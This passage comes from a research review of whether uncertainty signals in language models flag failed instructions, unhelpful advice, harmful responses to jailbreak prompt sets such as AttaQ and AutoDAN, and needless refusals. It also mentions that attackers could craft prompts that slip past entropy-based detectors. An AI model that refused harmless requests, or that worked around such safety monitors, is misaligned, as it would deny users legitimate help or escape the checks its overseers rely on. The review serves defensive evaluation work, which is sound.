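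Heo and colleagues attribute the AUROC of 0.61 to length, since failures tended to be longer. Their results for instructions about how a response must begin or end fit this explanation well. The 13B model's failures on these instructions averaged 338 tokens and its successes 221. Sequence likelihood, which makes long responses look uncertain, had an AUROC of 0.66, while perplexity, which divides by length, had 0.33. Over all instructions, however, the 13B model's failures averaged only 12 tokens longer than its successes, with a standard deviation of about 180. That gap would give length alone an AUROC of only about 0.52, so length probably isn't the whole explanation.

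### Holding length and task quality fixed

Task quality, like length, complicated the results. A response can do the task well without following its instruction, and vice versa. On a scale from 0 to 9, Llama 2 Chat 7B gave an average confidence of 7.5 to responses that did both well, 7.4 to good responses that broke the instruction, and 7.0 to poor responses that followed it. Task quality therefore affected the score more than instruction-following, the property under test. This may be because the prompt asked the model to rate "overall performance" and did not specifically mention the checkable instruction.

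Models also differ in how badly they fail, and flagrant failures are easier to detect than near misses.

To remove these differences, Heo and colleagues built a benchmark in which all four models scored the same responses. For the controlled version, GPT-4 wrote correct, plainly wrong and subtly wrong responses of similar length. One prompt is for a short résumé containing the keywords "friends" and "Hanson". The correct response includes both, the plainly wrong one includes neither, and the subtly wrong one includes only "Hanson". GPT-4 also rated how well each response did the task, and the researchers kept only those rated above 8 out of 9.

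Controlled-Easy compares 429 correct responses with 411 plainly wrong ones. Controlled-Hard compares the same correct responses with 381 subtly wrong ones. A third version, Realistic, has 369 correct and 345 wrong responses written by five chat models, with the same filter for task quality but no control of length. These are the AUROCs, as ranges over the four models:

| Signal | IFEval | Controlled-Easy | Controlled-Hard | Realistic |
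|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.50–0.53 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.48–0.53 |
| P(True), normalized | 0.47–0.57 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.56 |
| P(True), raw | 0.45–0.51 | 0.45–0.56 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.48–0.61 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.43–0.48 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.42–0.52 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.44–0.50 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.46–0.51 |
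| Probe | Not given | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.61–0.72 |

Probes and verbalized confidence detected obvious failures moderately well, but neither was much better than chance on subtle ones. How well normalized P(True) worked depended on the model. It did best on Phi-3-mini, with AUROCs of 0.72 on the easy version and 0.62 on the hard one, and was close to chance on Llama 2 Chat 7B. The paper also calls it reliable on the Realistic version, but this overstates its performance, since the AUROCs there were only 0.51 to 0.56.

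Sequence likelihood gives the best evidence for the length explanation. In the Realistic version, where wrong responses averaged 308 tokens and correct ones 235, it was the best signal apart from the probe. In Controlled-Easy, where the averages were 236 and 216, it performed worse than chance.

Two oddities in the detailed results make the Realistic figures look better than they should. Only 12 Realistic responses test instructions about which language to write in, yet all 24 AUROCs for this type are within 0.01 of those in the row above. The rows therefore appear to be running totals, each adding one more type of instruction. If so, the last row covers all the data, and sequence likelihood's AUROC in that row is only 0.57 or 0.58. (The 0.61 on IFEval would become 0.58.) The probe results don't have this problem, but they are averages over very small test sets. Because only 30% of the data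 was held out for testing, the language type has about four test responses, and three of the four probes scored 1.00 on it. Leaving that type out lowers the probes' averages to between 0.59 and 0.68.

The new benchmark's results mainly show how well a model can judge other models' text, because GPT-4 wrote every controlled response and each tested model wrote no more than about a quarter of the Realistic ones. Only the IFEval test measures a model's uncertainty about its own responses, and most signals failed there.

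All four models are also old. According to *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), most models now do well on the original IFEval. A newer model would produce fewer failures. If the remaining failures are mostly near misses, Controlled-Hard is the better guide to how well a signal can detect them.

### When uncertain claims make an answer better

Helpfulness and uncertainty can even rise together. Wu and colleagues found that adding helpful training examples to Llama-3.1-8B made it less truthful. They also tested the reverse by removing uncertain claims from the training data. They split its detailed human-written answers into single claims, scored the model's uncertainty about each one, and removed the most uncertain quarter. GPT-4o then joined the remaining claims into new answers. Models tuned on these answers made fewer false claims, but the judge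 rated them less helpful, and both changes were statistically significant.

This experiment suggests that a model's most uncertain claims often supply the detail that makes an answer useful. Filtering out uncertain claims could therefore make answers more truthful but less helpful. However, the experiment changed the training data, so it doesn't show what would happen if a system deleted uncertain claims from finished responses.

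Training on more niche detail didn't always make answers more helpful. As Wu and colleagues raised the share of detailed answers they used from 10% to 100%, the proportion of confirmed claims in biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%, and the helpfulness score fell from 22.1 to 15.6. By contrast, adding a helpful dataset or removing uncertain claims improved one measure at the expense of the other.

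Training the model to list its uncertain claims after each answer did not significantly change how helpful or truthful the answers were overall. The exception was the model tuned on the helpful dataset alone, where only 171 examples had such a list. On topics missing from Wikipedia, that model's share of confirmed claims fell from 77% to 68%, and its helpfulness score fell from 50 to 45.

The models learned to report their uncertainty. Whenever training included the detailed answers, the lists separated uncertain claims from certain ones with a balanced accuracy of 59% to 72%, where chance is 50%. The same lists were barely better than chance at separating false claims from true ones, so the problem was that the models' uncertainty was a poor indicator of whether a claim was true. A user of such a model gets an equally helpful answer, plus a list of claims to check that misses many of the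 false ones.

### Misreading what the user meant

A fluent and accurate response is no help if the model misunderstood the request. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies such misunderstandings with a puzzle. A person who sees a target pattern tells a model which pieces to place. The model sees 24 similar-looking pieces but not the target, so a description such as "the pink piece" may fit several of them.

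Each placement by GPT-4.1 had two measures of confidence, the token probability of the chosen piece and a belief that the model reported separately as a distribution over all the available pieces. The model chose the right piece in 53% of 554 placements. Its token probabilities averaged 97%, giving a calibration error of 0.44, compared with 0.15 for the reported belief. But the two measures were about equally good at separating right placements from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.65.

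The entropy of the reported belief separated wrong placements from right ones with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.66 for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Flagging the more uncertain half of the turns would catch 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones.

Belief entropy responds to some causes of error much more than to others. Rewording instructions from very specific to vague raised the error rate from 0% to 77% and entropy from 1.29 to 2.77 nats. Filling the board with look-alikes of the right piece raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but entropy rose by at most 0.19 nats per step. The models rarely spread their belief over the look-alikes. They often moved most of it to one wrong piece and stayed nearly as confident as before. High entropy can therefore indicate that a request lacks detail, but the model may still have confused two similar things when entropy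 is low.

A clarifying question would resolve many of these cases, but the models seldom asked one. When given the board as an image, GPT-4.1 asked one after 3.5% of instructions, and GPT-5, which asked most often, did so after 16.7%.

Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether warnings help people catch the errors. They showed 210 people recorded turns, without the model's board in most conditions, and asked whether they would accept each placement:

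| What the model's message contained | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Original message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where belief entropy was high | 60% | 50% |

The hedges in the third row required knowing which placements were wrong, so no real system could produce them. The hedges in the last row came from the model's own signal. With them, people rejected 7 percentage points more of the wrong placements than with the description alone, but also 18 points more of the right ones. This was a hard test, because the model's reported belief had an AUROC of 0.5 on the turns in the study, no better than chance. The result shows that hedges from an uninformative signal do harm, but not whether a signal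 with an AUROC of 0.65 would be good enough.

### Advice that varies between runs

Requests for advice are closer to everyday use of an assistant than puzzles are. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 requests for security and privacy advice from real conversations and had five models answer each one ten times. Three judge models scored the responses from 1 to 10 against a checklist of what a correct answer should include. Two of the judges gave their own responses the highest scores, and averaging the three judges' scores reduced this bias.

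To measure consistency, the judges extracted the sentences relevant to the checklist. An entailment model then compared these sentences in each of the 45 pairs of runs. A request counted as consistent if its average score was above 0.5.

| Model | Mean quality | Requests with mean quality of at least 7 | Consistent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
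| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

Among the other four models, better advice went with more consistent advice. Llama 4 gave the worst advice but was the most consistent, which brings the rank correlation across all five models to exactly zero. Its errors included mistaking "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline. A user who trusted Llama 4 because its advice was consistent would often get poor advice.

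Five models are too few to establish a trend, and comparing them gives little evidence of how well consistency identifies bad responses from any one model. An evaluator would need the correlation between quality and consistency across a single model's requests, which is not among the paper's main results.

The examples show why that correlation might be modest. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude 4.7 answered in one run that it guarantees encryption and validates the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both responses scored at least 9, but they can't both be right, so the disagreement exposed an error that the checklist missed. Two runs of Gemini 3.1 recommended the same default file permissions on Linux, but only one added stricter settings for private data. These responses also scored at least 9, but may differ only in how much detail they gave.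 A consistency score falls in both cases, though a user needs a warning mainly in the first.

### Preference, judge and reward scores

A preference between two whole responses reflects more aspects of helpfulness than any single check. Few studies have compared people's preferences with the responding model's uncertainty. The most similar studies use a reward model or a judge model instead of people.

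Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, used a version of Llama 2 7B trained with RLHF to be helpful. They sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts under each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, for 50,000 responses in total. They compared each response's reward with its log-probability under the model as it was before preference training. The rank correlation was 0.38, so more probable responses tended to get higher rewards.

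Between large sets of responses the relation reversed, with a correlation of −0.93 between average log-probability and average reward. Tan and colleagues derive this from the formula for preference training, in which the tuned model's log-probability is the earlier model's log-probability plus $r/\beta$, apart from a constant. Over a large sample from the tuned model, the average of the left-hand side settles near a fixed value, so

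$$\overline{\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}} + \frac{\bar{r}}{\beta} \approx \text{constant}$$

If one set's average log-probability is 10 nats lower than another's, its average reward should be about $10\beta$ higher. The two correlations don't conflict, because the first compares individual responses and the second compares averages.

Someone who wants to find a bad response needs the first figure. The −0.93 is also less precise than it looks. The researchers drew 2,000 resampled sets for each combination of settings, but each set contained 200,000 draws from the same 2,000 responses. Sets from one combination therefore have almost identical averages, so the correlation effectively compares 25 combinations.

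The 0.38 correlation also calls for caution because it uses the earlier model's probabilities, which preference training then changed. The log-probabilities are also summed over whole responses without dividing by length, so part of the correlation may reflect shorter responses getting higher rewards.

*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence from the responding model's own probabilities. GPT-4o-mini argued for or against the strengths of student essays, and GPT-5-mini scored the arguments for following instructions, justifying claims and citing the essay. On two sets of essays, the best confidence feature had rank correlations with the total score of 0.38 and 0.32 for supportive arguments, and 0.21 and 0.20 for critical ones.

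These figures would probably be lower on new essays, because the researchers computed eight statistics over many stretches of each response and reported only the best result for each target. For supportive arguments, the best feature was the median over the whole response on one set of essays and the spread among the first three tokens on the other. This difference also weakens the paper's claim that confidence in the first few tokens is consistently the best predictor. An evaluator would have to choose one feature in advance and test it on new essays.

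*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) found a stronger correlation, but on tasks less closely related to helpfulness. It ranked several solutions to the same problem by mean token entropy and by a judge's score. Solutions with lower entropy tended to score higher, with average rank correlations of 0.44 on sums and 0.56 on school mathematics. Each problem had one right answer, and the responding model was apparently a small base model, so the result may not apply to a chat model giving advice.

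Another way to test a signal is to let it choose among drafts. Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, generated 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. With Llama models, this raised accuracy on mathematics from 39% to 48% compared with a single response, but the overlap between news summaries and their references rose only from 21.3 to 21.9. (For the Qwen model, the summary scores for this method are identical to those for the paper's own method on all four measures, which suggests a copying error.)

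Choosing by self-certainty, another score computed from token probabilities, made the results worse on all three tasks, including code. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), which introduced the score, found that it gave better results on code than always taking the most likely token. The two papers may have tested different scores, since Choi and Li describe self-certainty as negative log-likelihood, while the original score measures how far the model's distribution over tokens is from uniform.

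None of these targets is a person's judgement of the response. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) found that several entropy measures are higher on multiple-choice questions where people disagree more. Human disagreement is different from response quality, because people can disagree about a question even when the model's response to it isn't bad. The paper leaves open-ended questions to later work.

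An evaluator could test whether an uncertainty signal tracks preference by sampling two responses to each prompt from the same chat model and having people pick the more helpful one without seeing the signal. The signal's score is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the lower uncertainty. With 400 pairs, a useless signal would usually score between about 45% and 55%. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes differences in prompt difficulty, but the evaluator should still check how often people chose the longer response. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that reward models give hedged statements lower scores, so replacing people with a reward model would be risky for any signal based on hedging.

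### The reward model's own uncertainty

Papers on preference training also use "uncertainty" to mean how uncertain a reward model's score is. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of estimating this. One method puts several small networks on top of the same language model and trains each to score responses. The mean of their scores is the reward, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty, which comes from limited preference data.

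Adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation gives an interval around each response's reward. If two responses have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, each plus or minus 0.3, the intervals don't overlap, and the reward model's preference for the first response counts as confident. If the margin is 0.5, the intervals overlap and the preference doesn't count as confident.

A reward model's uncertainty about its scores can be low when the chat model's uncertainty is high. For example, a chat model asked to name a bakery may spread its probability over hundreds of names, while the reward model scores each of them with a narrow interval. The opposite happens when the chat model writes fluently in a style that the preference data hardly covers. Evidence that a reward model's uncertainty identifies its unreliable scores is therefore not evidence that a chat model's token entropy or sample agreement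 tracks helpfulness.

Some reward models take an uncertainty signal as an input. In UALIGN, a method from Zhang and colleagues, that signal is the responding model's semantic entropy. Semantic entropy may then correlate with the reward simply because the reward model uses it, so anyone testing the signal on such a system needs quality scores from another source.

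## How well uncertainty finds harmful answers

Some of the highest AUROCs for any kind of quality come from tests of harm, but these tests use hostile prompts, which request something dangerous, often with added text meant to get around a model's safety training. A tuned assistant mostly refuses them in very predictable wording, so a signal can score well just by separating refusals from other responses. The results are much weaker evidence of how well a signal detects harmful responses to ordinary questions.

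### Three versions of Llama 2

Tomani and colleagues compared three models with 7 billion parameters: the Llama 2 base model, Vicuna (Llama 2 after supervised tuning on about 125,000 shared chatbot conversations), and the version of Llama 2 that Meta trained with RLHF. They used hostile prompts from two sets, AttaQ and AutoDAN, and counted a response as safe if it contained a refusal phrase. By that label, the base model responded safely to 7.4% of AttaQ prompts and 9.0% of AutoDAN prompts, Vicuna to 54.1% and 11.5%, and the RLHF model to 92.1% and 92.5%.

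These are the AUROCs for detecting unsafe responses:

| Prompts | Signal | Base | Supervised | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttaQ | Predictive entropy | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| AttaQ | Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| AttaQ | Negative log-likelihood | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| AttaQ | Hedging words | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| AutoDAN | Predictive entropy | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| AutoDAN | Semantic entropy | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
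| AutoDAN | Negative log-likelihood | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| AutoDAN | Hedging words | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Most uncertainty signals were near chance at detecting harmful answers from the base and supervised models, while all except the hedge count worked for the RLHF model. Tomani and colleagues conclude that RLHF makes a model's uncertainty more informative about safety. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Vicuna and Meta's model were also trained on different data.

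The values of 0.24 and 0.33 are well below chance, meaning that unsafe responses usually had lower semantic entropy than safe ones. One possible explanation is that the kinds of response a model rarely gives tend to have high entropy. If a model nearly always complies, its few refusals come mostly from prompts where its samples are split between refusing and complying, so the refusals have high entropy. If it nearly always refuses, its few harmful responses have high entropy for the same reason. This would also fit Vicuna's 0.45 on AttaQ, where it refused about half the time, but not the base model's 0.53. If this explanation is right, low entropy indicates a model's usual behaviour, which is safe only if the model usually refuses.

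### Harmful responses caught

Withholding the most uncertain tenth of the RLHF model's responses, ranked by negative log-likelihood, raised the safe rate from 92.1% to 95.1% on AttaQ and from 92.5% to 99.4% on AutoDAN. (An appendix attributes these curves to the 70-billion-parameter model, but they start at the smaller model's safe rates.)

The share of unsafe responses caught is a different quantity. Per 1,000 responses, these figures imply:

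| | AttaQ | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe before withholding | 79 | 75 |
| Unsafe among the 900 that remain | 44 | 5 |
| Unsafe responses caught | 35 (44%) | 70 (93%) |
| Safe responses withheld | 65 | 30 |

According to the paper's abstract, withholding can "increase safety by 70% up to 99%". These percentages are the shares of unsafe responses caught, at other thresholds. Catching 99% on AutoDAN meant withholding 10% of the safe responses. Catching 70% on AttaQ meant withholding 30% of them, or 276 safe responses withheld to catch 55 unsafe ones. Most of the safe responses in this test were refusals, so users lose little when those are withheld. They would lose more if the safe responses were useful answers.

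### The entropy gap

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They ran 1,000 hostile prompts on four instruction-tuned models and compared the mean token entropy of safe and harmful responses. The effect size is the difference between the two means divided by the typical spread. If both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, an effect size of $d$ would correspond to

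$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column uses this formula, so it is only approximate.

| Model | Entropy, safe | Entropy, harmful | Effect size | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
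| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The gap is consistent, but the harmful and safe groups overlap a lot. The best possible threshold for Llama-3.2-3B would flag a share of harmful responses only 30 percentage points higher than the share of safe responses it flagged. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference would be 57 points.

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training. Training repeatedly reinforces refusals, so the model's response to a harmful request becomes a mixture of a few refusal templates. The wording of each template is almost fixed, so entropy is low. When a hostile prompt succeeds, the model writes text that safety training discouraged, and its probabilities spread out. An analysis of single tokens supports this explanation, with the lowest entropy on words such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal", higher entropy on general vocabulary, and the highest on words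 that signal compliance, such as "sure" and "steps".

They conclude that models inherently "know" when they should refuse. The evidence does not establish this, because memorized refusal templates would produce the same gap in a model whose probabilities carried no other information about harm.

Shen and colleagues also used low entropy as a reward in further training. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average share of hostile prompts that the model resisted from 84.3% to 99.1%. Rewarding high entropy instead lowered it to 72.1%, and random rewards left it at 85.2%. Lowering entropy on such prompts therefore leads to more refusals. With more training, however, the models occasionally refused harmless questions too, and their scores on competition mathematics fell, so they stopped training after 30 steps. These side effects suggest that the reward did not target harm specifically.

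### Harm or refusal

A keyword label treats harm and the absence of a refusal as the same thing, so it cannot show which of the two a signal detects. Tomani and colleagues report two checks of their label in their appendix.

For AutoDAN, three people judged each response, and their majority verdict always matched the keyword test, so the AUROC of 0.99 is not due to bad labels. But because every safe response contained a refusal phrase and no harmful response did, these responses can't be used to tell whether uncertainty tracks harmfulness or just the absence of a refusal phrase. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled all of the RLHF model's AutoDAN responses safe, leaving no unsafe responses to compute an AUROC with.

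For AttaQ, Llama Guard's labels gave very different results for the RLHF model:

| Signal | Keyword label | Llama Guard label |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Hedging words | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy fell to chance, while the hedge count went from useless to excellent. Length is a likely cause, because the experiment didn't control for it and a few long responses labelled unsafe could produce both high values. Llama Guard had also missed every harmful AutoDAN response, so its labels are weak evidence in either direction. Refusal phrases can also mislead safety classifiers. For Vicuna, negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.29 with these labels, so responses labelled unsafe tended to look more certain than the rest.

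A better test would change the wording of refusals and keep the safety of the model the same. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, did this for a different purpose, which was to reduce needless refusals. They tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. In one version, each safety response opened with a stock refusal and then gave reasons. In another, it gave only the reasons, such as that the act is illegal and could hurt people. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

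| Measure | Refusal and reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests obeyed (AdvBench) | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests obeyed (MaliciousInstruct) | 2% | 6% |
| First-token entropy, harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| First-token entropy, ordinary requests (AlpacaEval) | 0.62 | 0.76 |

On AdvBench, both versions obeyed the same share of harmful requests, but the entropy of the first token differed by a factor of almost 30. Entropy was much lower on harmful requests than on ordinary ones in the version with stock refusals, but higher in the version without them. The same reversal occurred in the Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models.

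This is strong evidence that very low entropy at the start of a response comes from stock wording and isn't needed for safe behaviour. But Kim and Kim measured only the first token, while the entropy gap is an average over the response. They also averaged over all responses to a set of prompts instead of comparing harmful with safe responses from one model.

The table also suggests what would happen outside a test of hostile prompts. Ordinary helpful responses don't begin with a stock refusal, so their entropy may be as high as that of harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts, of which 20 are hostile. The model refuses 18 of them and gives 2 harmful responses, and it answers the other 980 prompts helpfully. Suppose also that every refusal has lower entropy than every harmful response, but helpful and harmful responses have the same distribution of entropy. On the hostile prompts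 alone, AUROC is 1. On all 1,000 prompts, it is

$$\frac{18 \times 1 + 980 \times 0.5}{998} \approx 0.51$$

A signal that was near-perfect in the laboratory would be useless in deployment unless the system first identified hostile prompts by other means. The decisive test is therefore to compute AUROC for separating harmful from harmless responses, using only responses that comply. This requires labels based on the content of each response, and an evaluator should match the two groups for length and topic.

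### Needless refusals

Needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to blow up a balloon, probably have low entropy too, because they use the same templates as justified refusals.

Kim and Kim's results fit this. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the version of Llama-3.1-8B with stock refusals complied 39% of the time, and its first-token entropy averaged 0.25, compared with 0.62 on ordinary requests. The version trained only on reasons complied 71% of the time, and its entropy averaged 0.84. Lower entropy therefore went with more needless refusals. These are averages over whole sets of prompts, so they don't show the entropy of the needless refusals alone.

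Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer an explanation for such refusals. Harmful training prompts contain harmless parts, such as "can you help me" or "create a video", and the model learns to associate these with refusal too. To test this, they removed the harmful intent from training prompts and kept the rest. A Llama 3 model with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned prompts. After tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training data also included ordinary instructions, it refused 71% of the cleaned prompts and 45% of looser rewordings that dropped several details.

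One of Xue and colleagues' models, tuned on refusals and ordinary instructions, refused 96% of school mathematics problems, up from none before tuning. They didn't measure uncertainty. But if a model has learned to refuse in response to a harmless cue, there is no reason to expect it to be uncertain when the cue appears. A system that withholds uncertain responses would then let these refusals through.

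Reducing needless refusal may not affect harmful compliance, or vice versa. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.03 between the two across 21 models, and concludes that a model's refusal rate is essentially no guide to its vulnerability. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship is still possible. An evaluator should test an uncertainty signal separately on each kind of error.

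### Refusals that change with the wording

A model may always refuse a request but always comply with a paraphrase of it. Sampling either prompt repeatedly would show no disagreement, even though the model's decision depends on an irrelevant difference in wording.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked for such cases. They took 2,000 prompts from existing sets, most of them built to provoke needless refusals, and wrote several paraphrases of each, for a total of about 10,000 prompts. Nine models answered them at a temperature of 0, and a keyword test labelled the refusals. For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted, and computed a "confusion" score. These are some of the results:

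| Model | Prompts refused | Refusals with a high confusion score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts, but their confusion scores differed greatly. Anonto and colleagues conclude that a refusal rate alone does not show how consistent a model's refusals are.

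However, the score is hard to interpret as a measure of inconsistency. Half of its weight comes from the difference in perplexity between the refused and accepted prompts, and most of the rest comes from differences between their tokens. The score therefore rises as the prompts become less alike, although one might expect a contradiction to be worse between nearly identical prompts. The study also measures the perplexity of the prompts, so it doesn't test whether uncertainty about a response reveals an unstable refusal. A simple alternative is to sample responses to several paraphrases of a prompt and measure how often the model switches between refusing and answering.

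*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested more directly whether models make the same decision to refuse or answer when a request is reworded. It used three wordings each of 300 requests that ranged from safe to clearly harmful. The two Claude models made the same decision on all three wordings for 87% to 89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for 75%. The paper also reports that models are rarely ambivalent, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with three wordings the rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so this finding follows from the design.

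The main experiment asked each model to predict whether it would refuse and to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The model then received the request in a new conversation. The last column below follows from the paper's other figures:

| Model | Accuracy, all predictions | Accuracy at confidence 5 | Accuracy below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.3% | about 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 96.4% | about 87% |
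| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 89.8% | about 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 76.3% | about 94% |

Low confidence was a useful warning of errors for the Claude models and a weak one for GPT-5.2, which made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence. Llama's lower-confidence predictions were more accurate than its higher-confidence ones. On requests where the decision changed with the wording, the four models' accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%.

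Gondil suggests sending low-confidence cases to a person. This could catch unpredictable decisions, but the test compared predictions with what the model did, not with what it should have done. A model that always obeyed a dangerous request, and confidently predicted that it would, would get a perfect score.

Newer assistants also complicate any signal based on stock refusals, because they often refuse one part of a request and help with another. Counting only complete refusals changed the measured accuracy of the Claude and GPT models by 15 to 32 percentage points but barely changed Llama's.

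### Harmful advice without a hostile prompt

If a parent asks how to treat a child's burn and a model recommends butter in all ten samples, semantic entropy is zero and every token may be highly probable, even though the advice is harmful. Tomani and colleagues and Shen and colleagues tested only hostile prompts, so their results don't show whether an uncertainty signal would detect harmful advice like this. Labeling answers by whether they contain a refusal phrase wouldn't separate good advice from harmful advice here, because neither contains one.

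The evidence on false answers is a better guide to harmful ones, since much harmful advice is harmful because it is wrong. That evidence doesn't cover harmful information that is accurate, such as working instructions for a weapon.

Consistent harmful responses are also a problem with hostile prompts. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of research projects run by AI systems, describes a project that set out to use semantic entropy to detect attempts to get around safety training, on the idea that such prompts set safety training against instruction-following and so produce inconsistent responses. The project later turned to a "consistency confound", the hypothesis that most of the attempts semantic entropy missed had produced near-duplicate responses with only one or two meanings. Its listed risks include that complex but harmless prompts can have high entropy, and that attackers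 could learn to write prompts that produce consistent harmful responses.

In models that reason before answering, a drop in entropy may mean only that the model has chosen a reasoning path, which could lead to a harmful response or a safe one. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) treats such drops as points where the model stops reconsidering its path.

To find harmful advice, an evaluator would do better to train a probe on expert-labeled responses to ordinary questions, or to compare the advice with advice from other developers' models.

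### Moral dilemmas

Some questions about harm have no agreed answer, and a confident response to them may be worse than an uncertain one. Researchers have measured uncertainty on such questions with the entropy of a two-way choice, which is 1 bit if the model chooses each option with probability 0.5 and 0.47 bits if it chooses one with probability 0.9.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) found that most of 28 models were uncertain in ambiguous moral scenarios and chose the commonsense option in clear ones. However, most models from OpenAI and Anthropic were confident in both. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that people often expressed indecision about who should receive an organ, while models did so less. The researchers also tested whether an explicit option to flip a coin would change this.

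Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, studied 32 open models on variants of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who is harmed. Confidence varied more between models than between the nine moral dimensions tested, so it seems to depend more on how developers built and trained a model than on the dilemma. The researchers then applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, while the models answered. With dropout, total entropy is the sum of the average entropy within runs and the disagreement between runs, called mutual information. For example, if one run gives an option a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average probability is 0.5 and total entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits is the average within runs and 0.53 bits is disagreement.

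Dropout raised total entropy mainly by adding disagreement, and the models' choices moved closer to people's. Part of this improvement may be mechanical, because if people split 60 to 40 and a model always picks the same side, almost anything that pushes its probability toward one half brings it closer to the human split. Kwon and colleagues measured agreement with human preferences, so their result doesn't show that uncertainty identifies harmful advice. In a dilemma where reasonable people disagree, a system that withheld every uncertain response would keep the overconfident ones.

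## Setting a threshold and testing it on new prompts

A system that withholds uncertain responses needs a threshold, or cut-off, above which a response counts as too uncertain to release. AUROC doesn't provide one. It summarizes how a signal does at every possible cut-off, while a running system uses only one. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, make this exact. Let $\pi$ be the share of responses that are bad, and $R_m$ the share of those bad responses that a reviewer finds by reading the most uncertain fraction $m$ of all responses. Then

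$$\int_0^1 R_m\,dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

AUROC gives equal weight to a signal's performance whether a team reviews 5% of responses or 80%, although few teams could review 80%.

Gulati and Wunder tested two uncertainty signals on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to school mathematics problems. One was a probe, and the other was the probability of "yes" when the model judged its own solution. The probe's AUROC was 0.86 and the self-judgment's was 0.87, a difference that could be chance. But a reviewer who read the 5% of answers rated most uncertain would find 40% of the errors using the probe and only 31% using the self-judgment.

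### Choosing the cut-off

An evaluator can set and test a cut-off in four steps:

1. Collect and label responses to prompts like those the system will receive, and split them into a calibration set and a test set. Keep all responses to one prompt in the same set. Training a probe or choosing among signals needs a further set.
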